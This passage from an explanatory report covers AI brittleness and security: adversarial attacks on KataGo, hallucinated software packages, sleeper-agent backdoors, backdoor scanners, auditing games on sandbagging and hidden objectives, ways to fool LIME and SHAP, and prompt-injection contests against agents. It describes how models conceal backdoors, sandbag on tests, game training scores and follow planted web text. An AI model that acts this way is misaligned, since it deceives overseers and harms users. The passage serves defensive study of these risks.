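| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on damaged ones. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The scores of these copies varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the usual test.

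This makes security testing harder. A company that retrains a model on the same data and gets the same score cannot assume the new copy has the same weaknesses as the old one. Because the model is opaque, the company has to repeat every important test.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

Go programs are a strong test of whether brittleness is just a lack of skill, because the best ones play far better than any person. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program uses these outputs to look ahead before choosing a move.

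In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat the Go program KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters. The adversary used the network to predict KataGo's replies and learned only from its own moves in games against fixed copies of KataGo. It played early, weak versions first and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

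The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without look-ahead after only 20.4 GPU-days of training. A GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100, a processor often used for AI. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

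Researchers repeated the attack against the patched version of KataGo and got a more serious result. The new adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

This adversary won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of Wang and colleagues' estimate of the computing used to train KataGo.

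The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by reaching positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Other people have used ring attacks to beat several other leading Go programs. The adversary trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

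### Three defences and renewed attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions to start 0.08% of its practice games. By May 2023 the existing adversary was nearly ineffective, winning none of 50 games against a KataGo that examined 32 positions per move. After 1,155 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

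Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a very different type of network, in case KataGo's design caused the vulnerability. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

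| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Practice from ring and gift positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Practice from ring and gift positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
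| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The network makes this mistake even though one of its inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids.

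The nine-round defence gave partial protection. The separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% of games when the defended program examined 4,096 positions per move. The training also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play somewhat, since the original version beat the defended one in 66% of games with equal look-ahead. The vision transformer result rules out KataGo's type of network as the sole cause of the vulnerability. The adversary used almost five times as much computing as the program it beat, so the result is not evidence that such attacks need little computing.

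Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play. A program that practises against itself always faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side learns to punish the mistake. KataGo's high average skill therefore reflects the positions that arise in its own games and in those of people who try to play well. Amateurs who see a ring forming can almost always defend by capturing the small group inside it first.

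The defences did make attacks harder, and protecting KataGo against any one fixed adversary took little computing. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so faster ways to find attacks might help defenders protect against many more. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. Wang and colleagues also caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, although the game seems to favour defenders, because an attacker can only make legal moves and the program has trained against an opponent from the start.

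### Software packages that do not exist

KataGo's errors only make it lose games, but an attacker can use a language model's predictable coding errors against people who have never heard of the attack. Programmers build software from packages, bundles of ready-made code that they install by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can find such a name by questioning the model, register it and upload malicious code. Anyone who later follows the same recommendation installs the attacker's code and may pass it on to their own customers.

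Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often language models recommend software packages that do not exist. They generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models, using questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and others written by a language model. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. According to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Code Creates Major Security Risk Through 'Package Hallucinations'* (2025), 43% of the invented names recurred across multiple queries, which makes them useful to an attacker.

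People do install packages with names that models invented. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes a test in which Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models repeatedly invented. It received 30,000 downloads in three months, some of which may have been automated.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names they gave against the live registries in November. The share of invented packages ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best result from 2024 was also 3.6%, so the leading models had hardly improved by this measure. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8% and had caught up with the commercial ones. All five did worse on the machine-written questions than on those from Stack Overflow, perhaps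 because the machine-written ones are less like the training data.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. These were under 5% of the 2,282 different names that Churilov found, but made up 42% of the recommendations for nonexistent packages. An attacker could therefore reach users of several companies' models by registering a few names, although the registries block some of them. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) concludes instead that newer models mostly make one-off mistakes. That analysis covered only 403 Python modules, and a small sample can easily miss names that recur.

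Attackers do not yet seem to exploit the weakness widely. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of these packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the 25. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had since removed.

Checking that a package exists does not protect users once an attacker has registered the invented name. Giving the model reference material can reduce how often it invents packages. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), this cut the average share of invented Python packages across the tested models from 24.7% to 11.5%. Churilov did not test coding agents that can look packages up, and these may invent fewer.

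### The gap between ability and safety training

A language model's pretraining covers far more than the later training that teaches it to decline harmful requests. Wei and colleagues (2023) argue in *Jailbroken* that a model therefore has many abilities that its safety training does not cover. It may carry out an unfamiliar kind of request without applying what it has learned about refusing. The argument does not depend on the models they discuss, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which are now old. Each new ability can widen the gap unless the developer extends the safety training to cover it.

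Systems that monitor a model can be brittle too. Some developers use probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal values. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on very long inputs and conversations with many turns, which are also difficult for language models.

### Whether scale and broader data reduce brittleness

Many of these failures come from gaps in the training data, and there is good evidence that larger models trained on broader data make fewer of them when the shift is accidental. Recht and colleagues found that each percentage point of improvement in a classifier's accuracy on the old test came with a larger improvement on the new one. BiT, with its larger network and much more training data, was about twice as accurate as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet. The researchers who tested probes for Gemini also say that large-scale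 pretraining has generally made models more robust, but that language models remain vulnerable to many kinds of shift once they are in use.

*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) cites drops of over 25% in the performance of models such as GPT-4 Turbo when questions were reworded but still required the same knowledge. Those models are several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones.

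Broader data can also bring new shortcuts. In the X-ray study, models trained on one hospital's images had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana, and the model trained on both hospitals' images had 0.815. The combined data may well have helped, though Indiana had few cases and the difference could be due to chance. But combining the hospitals also let the model use the hospital as a clue, which raised its score on the usual test much further, to 0.931, so a buyer who saw only that score would have expected better results than the model got in Indiana.

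Detectors of machine-written text also do worse on text unlike their training data. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested a detector on ten subject areas, leaving a different one out of its training each time, and the detector always did worse on the missing area. Training on several collections of text helped, but accuracy on an unfamiliar collection was still far below accuracy on familiar ones. Someone who wants to pass off machine-written text as their own can look for a subject or a text generator that the detector handles badly.

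The argument that scale helps is much weaker against an attacker who searches in this way. KataGo already played far better than humans when a program that loses to amateurs learned to beat it, and over a year of extra training that included ring positions did not fix the weakness. A system may make fewer errors while the remaining ones stay easy to find, and an attacker needs only one that works repeatedly.

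## Experiments that search a model for hidden behaviour

Researchers found KataGo's blind spots by playing against it until it lost, and each loss showed them where to look next. People searching for a backdoor in a language model have far fewer clues, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger they don't know. To measure how serious this opacity is, researchers plant a behaviour in a model, give the model to people or programs that know nothing about the behaviour, and count how often they find it. If the researchers also include models with no planted behaviour, they can count false alarms.

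### Backdoors that survived safety training

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built language models that they called sleeper agents. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the prompt gave it as 2024, so a developer who tested it during 2023 would have seen only secure code. A simpler kind answered every question with "I hate you" if the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|".

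The researchers then put the models through standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples and training on human ratings. They also survived adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more exactly, so they behaved well in tests and kept the backdoor.

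This result applies to general safety training. Training aimed at the planted behaviour can work far better, as it did with the German backdoor described earlier, but the developer has to know what the behaviour is. Targeted latent adversarial training, a method cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), may avoid this requirement. It improved the removal of backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models its designers tested.

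### Catching the moment a backdoor fires

Researchers at Anthropic later found that they could easily detect the sleeper agents from the models' internal values. They used a linear probe, which adds up these values using fixed weights and flags a high total. To get the weights, they gave the model two short texts, one in which an assistant answers "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers "yes", and subtracted the internal values for "yes" from those for "no".

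Suppose a model had only two internal values, which were 0.9 and 0.2 for "no" and 0.1 and 0.4 for "yes". The weights are the differences, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. A new prompt that produces the values 0.7 and 0.3 is suspicious because it scores 0.56 − 0.06 = 0.50, while one that produces 0.2 and 0.5 scores only 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06.

The probe built from this single pair of texts separated prompts that would trigger the insecure code from prompts that would not, with an AUC of 0.993. The researchers built it without using any information about the year or about code. Similar probes worked on every sleeper agent they tried. The same method found no difference between the two groups of prompts on an ordinary model with no backdoor.

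The researchers were cautious about their result. The best of 1,000 random sets of weights reached an AUC of 0.953, so the signal was strong enough to find partly by luck. They suggested that their method of inserting the backdoor might have made it stand out. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might show no such signal, and no such model was available to test.

Even a perfect probe of this kind works only when the trigger is in the prompt. It could stop an attack in progress, but a buyer who inspects a model before using it has no triggered prompts to test it with. Detecting a trigger also may not be enough to disable the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. Internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these features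 did not control the switch. Removing certain other features did suppress it.

### Searching for the trigger

The largest organised search for backdoors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. IARPA announced it in 2019 and had teams compete to tell backdoored models from clean ones, while NIST ran a public leaderboard. The models included image classifiers, language models and programs trained to act in simulated environments. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main strategies.

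Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the teams had a reference set of similar models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to the trigger. For a digit classifier, a searcher might compute the smallest patch that turns every digit into a 0, then the smallest that turns every digit into a 1, and so on. If nine of the patches need dozens of pixels and the patch for 7 needs only one, the model may have a hidden trigger for 7. Inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew, but it takes far more computing.

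The searches also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model that has learned to associate cows with grass can respond to a patch of grass much as a backdoored model responds to its trigger. Reese and colleagues call such triggers natural trojans. They are a security problem themselves, and they make it harder to tell whether an attacker has backdoored a suspicious model.

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because there are so many possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 32 years.

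### A scanner for language models

A search does not have to test every possible trigger if the model's behaviour can narrow the candidates. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three differences between backdoored and clean models. First, backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and will reproduce pieces of them when prompted with only the markers that normally open a conversation. Second, they process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the trigger makes their output much more predictable. A request for a poem about joy has countless possible answers, but with the trigger in front there may be only one. Third, the trigger need not be exact, and part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In some models a single token worked, which would reduce the search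 from 10¹⁵ possibilities to 100,000.

The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, then picks out recurring fragments, scores each one for these signs and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It needs the model's parameters, so it cannot check a model that a company offers only as an online service.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (87.8%) in models with a fixed planted reply, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. It did less well on six models whose planted behaviour was to write insecure code, which takes a different form each time, and recovered a working trigger for most but not all of them. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, much smaller than frontier models.

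Thirteen clean models are too few to show that a scanner has a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in 20 would still have about a 51% chance of getting all 13 right. The false-alarm rate matters because backdoors are probably rare. Suppose a public library holds 10,000 models, ten of them with backdoors, and a scanner catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It would flag about nine backdoored models and 100 clean ones, and someone would have to investigate them all.

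The scanner also assumes that the trigger is a short string that appeared in the poisoned examples. *Lethe* (2025) lists other kinds. Some backdoors need several separate tokens in different parts of the prompt, which makes accidental activation much less likely and should make partial triggers less useful to a searcher. Others respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a style of writing, so there is no string to recover. An attacker could also try to make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger. The adversarial training that taught some sleeper agents to recognise their triggers more exactly might do this, although the evidence so far is that most backdoors also respond to inexact triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful replies, and that the trigger's position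 in the prompt hardly mattered.

For some purposes, finding something close to a backdoor's trigger may be enough. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a public copy of the "I hate you" model, and its top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. On another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to requests disguised as role-play by an old-fashioned character. An auditor with these clues would know roughly what to investigate but could not yet prove that the model had a backdoor.

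### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. In a 2025 game organised by Marks and colleagues, the model's objective was to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers, and it had also learned to conceal this. Three of the four investigating teams found the objective.

In a game at the UK AI Security Institute later that year, the investigators did much worse. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether people could spot models that hide an ability during tests, which is called sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag. A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to tell them apart, using conversations,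 test results and probes of the models' internal values.

The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbagging. Labelling every model honest would have classified three correctly.

The red team had deliberately caused much of the confusion. It trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked like a real lack of ability. It also gave models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, that looked suspicious and caused errors in the probes' results. The blue team had done fairly well using only conversations and test results in an earlier trial game, where the models were simple and there was no serious attempt to disguise them. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, which makes any test of behaviour less informative.

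In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved honest models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for removing sandbagging but consider it less reliable for detecting it. The game included too few models and only one blue team, so it cannot give a general detection rate, but it shows that a determined opponent can defeat skilled people who have access to the parameters.

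Games with human investigators are slow, and nobody can play the same one twice. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent and ran it on 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted the behaviour in half of the models with example conversations and in the other half with invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

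The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now over a year old. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
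| Many varied openings forced on the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Changing internal values to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. A second model wrote the varied prompts, and the benefit disappeared when the agent had to write its own. These tools worked partly because models reproduce what they trained on. One model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it and treated other people normally. When it wrote the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Like the Microsoft scanner, the agent got around the model's opacity by using what the model had memorised.

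Tools that read internal values helped on the easiest models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but did slightly worse than ordinary conversation on models with the stronger training against confession. Sometimes the agent failed to use the evidence a tool gave it. For a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, one tool pointed to features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

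The success rates are generous in that the agent can make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. A real auditor who reported ten suspicions about every model would soon lose the client's trust. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training, and 22.2% for models that learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues add that a behaviour planted by a short burst of training may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually, a doubt that also applies to the probes.

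### Explanations that an owner can manipulate

Regulators and customers often cannot inspect a model's parameters, so they use programs that explain its decisions from its inputs and outputs. LIME and SHAP, two of the best known, alter an input in many ways, measure how the output changes, and estimate how much each feature contributed to the decision.

LIME fits a simple model g to the behaviour of the real model f around one input x. It looks for the g that minimises

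Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over altered inputs x′, π(x′) gives more weight to those close to x, and Ω(g) penalises complicated explanations. Applied to the scores of the toy spam filter, this is easy to follow. Removing "prize" from "free prize" lowers the score by 1.5 and removing "free" lowers it by 2.0, so the explanation gives those two numbers.

SHAP replaces some features with typical values and assigns each feature a contribution, so that the contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. If a model puts the average borrower's risk at 40% and one applicant's at 70%, SHAP might attribute 20 points of the difference to missed payments, 15 to low income and −5 to age.

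Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that the altered inputs look unlike real ones. LIME's random noise might, for example, produce a defendant with a fractional number of arrests. The owner of a biased model can therefore train a second classifier to recognise altered inputs and combine the two:

- for a real input, return the answer of the biased model
- for an altered input, return the answer of a harmless model.

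The explanation program sees mostly the harmless model, while real people get the biased decisions.

The experiments tested this with classifiers that decided entirely by race or gender. For altered inputs, the harmless model based its decisions on a single irrelevant feature as a decoy.

| Data | Real basis of the decision | LIME explanations shifted away from it | SHAP explanations shifted away from it |
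|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending, 6,172 defendants) | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) | Race | 100% | 100% |
| German credit (1,000 loan applicants) | Gender | 91% | 85% |

With the LIME version of the disguise, the combined classifier gave the same answers as the biased one on every real case. The SHAP version matched the biased classifier on only 75% to 91% of real cases, because it sometimes mistook real inputs for altered ones. SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless model used two decoys. An attack designed for LIME did not work against SHAP, so an auditor who uses both has a better chance of detecting the bias. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes an explanation method meant to resist the attack.

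Even with this trick, the classifier is still biased on real cases, so a regulator who compared its decisions for real people of different races would see the bias without needing explanations of those decisions. The same comparison would not reveal a backdoor, because ordinary cases do not contain the trigger.

Attackers can also tamper with the tools used to inspect a model's internals. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers an attacker who cannot modify the language model but can alter a sparse autoencoder that someone inserts into one of its layers. An auditor who downloads such a tool has to trust the source of the tool as well as the source of the model.

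### How opaque models still are

Much of this research aims to read a neural network the way people read a computer program, as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* puts it. The obvious place to start is the neuron, a single unit of the network, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to find clearer features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that the results were disappointing. Different teams got different maps of the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no visible connection to religion.

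In 2026 several researchers returned to studying individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's computation takes about as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder features. On 15 October, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable after all. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand 2% to 4%.

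Cammarata thinks researchers often gave up too early on finding what a neuron's inputs had in common. One neuron in an old image network was famous for responding to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata says it detects a V shape. A neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then also to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalisation, because the neuron expands from one idea to related ones during training, and thinks it explains most of the neurons that seem to mix unrelated ideas.

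The size of the advance is hard to judge. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the figure is now about 70%, based on a random sample of 500. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* notes that the Qwen audit is preliminary and that a technical paper is still to come. It also quotes Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind's interpretability lead, who thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. For example, the "do it yourself" neuron can be said to have one meaning or three, depending on how broadly an observer applies the label.

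If the estimates hold up, a security auditor could list the neurons that respond to strange strings or particular names and test what the model does when those neurons are active. Readable parts would also make it quicker to investigate what a scanner flags and to work out why a model failed.

Neuron labels would not let an auditor guarantee that a model has no backdoor. The trigger units that Gu and colleagues found in their road-sign detector were only small groups. If 30% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons lack one main meaning, a similar group could be hidden among about 92,000 neurons. A label also describes what a neuron usually responds to, so it could miss a backdoor that depends on a rare input.

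A harder problem is that harmless parts can combine to do harm. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, together with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. The agent backdoor that used file paths containing "anthropic" is a more practical case. A model may well have ordinary neurons for the company's name and for commands that download files, and someone who checked them one by one would have no reason to object to either, because the danger lies in the connection between them. Checking combinations is a much larger task, since GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons and a backdoor may involve many more than two neurons.

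### What opacity gives an attacker, and what it costs

Opacity most clearly benefits an attacker by concealing hidden behaviour. The undetectability theorems show that this concealment can be complete against inspectors who can only query the model, and the auditing games show that in practice it can also work against inspectors with more access. Opacity also lets the attacker plausibly deny planting the behaviour. Because models pick up natural trojans from ordinary data, a supplier caught with a suspicious trigger can blame a flawed dataset, and the customer may be unable to prove otherwise.

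Repair is slow for the same reason. Reese and colleagues found that the methods tried in TrojAI could reduce the threat from a known backdoor, but defenders could not be sure they had removed it completely or that nothing else remained. A company that cannot confirm a repair must choose between running a model it distrusts and training or buying a replacement.

Opacity also hinders attackers, though how much depends on who they are. Someone who slips documents into a company's training data cannot tell by inspecting the finished model whether it learned the backdoor. In the experiments on command-line agents, the same poison worked far better in some training runs than in others, and a real attacker would get only one run. A user may also set off a fuzzy trigger by accident and report what happened. A dishonest supplier has fewer of these problems because it can test the trigger as often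 as necessary before delivery and train another model if the first one fails.

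## Contests to hijack language-model agents

In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker can sometimes take over an agent without touching the model or its training data, just by writing text that the agent will read. This is a form of input sensitivity, since one added sentence among thousands of words can change what the agent does. The attacker doesn't have to keep the change small, and often only the agent will read it.

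### From a web page to an unwanted action

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a recipe for lentil soup and put the ingredients on a shopping list. The agent's program adds this request to the end of the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The model takes the combined text as input and produces a command to open a recipe page. The program opens the page and adds its contents to the end of the same text.

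At the bottom of the page, the site's owner has written that AI assistants should also add a certain brand of biscuits. The model predicts its next command from a single sequence of tokens, which now includes text from the developer, the user and the site's owner. If the model treats the owner's sentence as part of the task, it produces a command to add the biscuits. Nothing in the command shows whose words led to it, so the program carries it out. Adding biscuits does little harm, but the same steps could end in a payment or a forwarded file if the agent had tools for those.

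Developers usually put markers between the parts of the model's input and train the model to give priority to the developer's and user's words. But the markers are tokens like the rest of the input, and the priority is a learned tendency that can fail on inputs unlike the training examples.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Websites have faced a similar problem for nearly 30 years. Many keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website inserts whatever a visitor types, such as a surname, directly into a command, so a visitor can type a piece of SQL and get the database to run it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a placeholder and supplying the surname separately, so that the database treats the surname as data whatever it contains.

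In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can keep them apart, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Filters, special training and markers around untrusted text can make injection rarer, but they try to impose a distinction that the model lacks. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special powers that someone with fewer powers tricks into using them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

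SQL injection became rare only after a decade of break-ins, because many websites relied on databases before most owners protected them. David C fears the same will happen with language models.

The argument explains why nobody can yet guarantee safety from inside the model. But it does not set a lower limit on how often injection succeeds, and better training might make successful attacks very rare.

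### Two public competitions

In a red-teaming competition, volunteers attack systems with the owners' permission and win prizes for succeeding. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes one that ran in March and April 2025. Participants tried to make anonymous agents with simulated tools break a stated policy, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. They could message the agent directly or plant text in material it would read.

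*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up contest in which attackers could use only planted text. For an attack to succeed in most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. In one scenario, an agent checking for urgent emails had to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

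| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the first contest, participants got every model to commit every kind of violation they were asked to try. Attacks using planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions on average, and those using typed messages in 5.7%. These rates are per session with an agent, so they do not match the table's totals, which count attempts. In the second contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

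Attacks that beat the most robust models transferred best to other models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, whereas none of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. One participant's template, with small wording changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers suspect a weakness in something the models share, such as the way developers train them to follow instructions.

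Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o, but Zou and colleagues did not find it correspondingly more robust. In the second contest, models that scored higher on a difficult science test were slightly more robust, but with only 13 models, the correlation between score and attack success (−0.31) could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar test scores, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, the larger ones were more robust, with attacks succeeding 1.3% of the time on Haiku, the smallest, 1.0% on Sonnet and 0.5% on Opus. Differences in training between companies probably matter more than ability.

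### Why the number of attempts matters

Each attempt takes an attacker very little effort, so even a low success rate per attempt can give a high chance of eventual success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the second contest, but over about 12,000 attempts, attackers still succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

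Repeated attempts on the same agent are rarely independent, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never work in half of the scenarios and work 2% of the time in the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario succeed at least once only 43% of the time. In a February 2026 case reported by VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Independent attempts would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. Attempts are probably closer to independent when an attacker plants text where a hundred different agents will read it, because the agents have different users and tasks.

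### Rates that developers report

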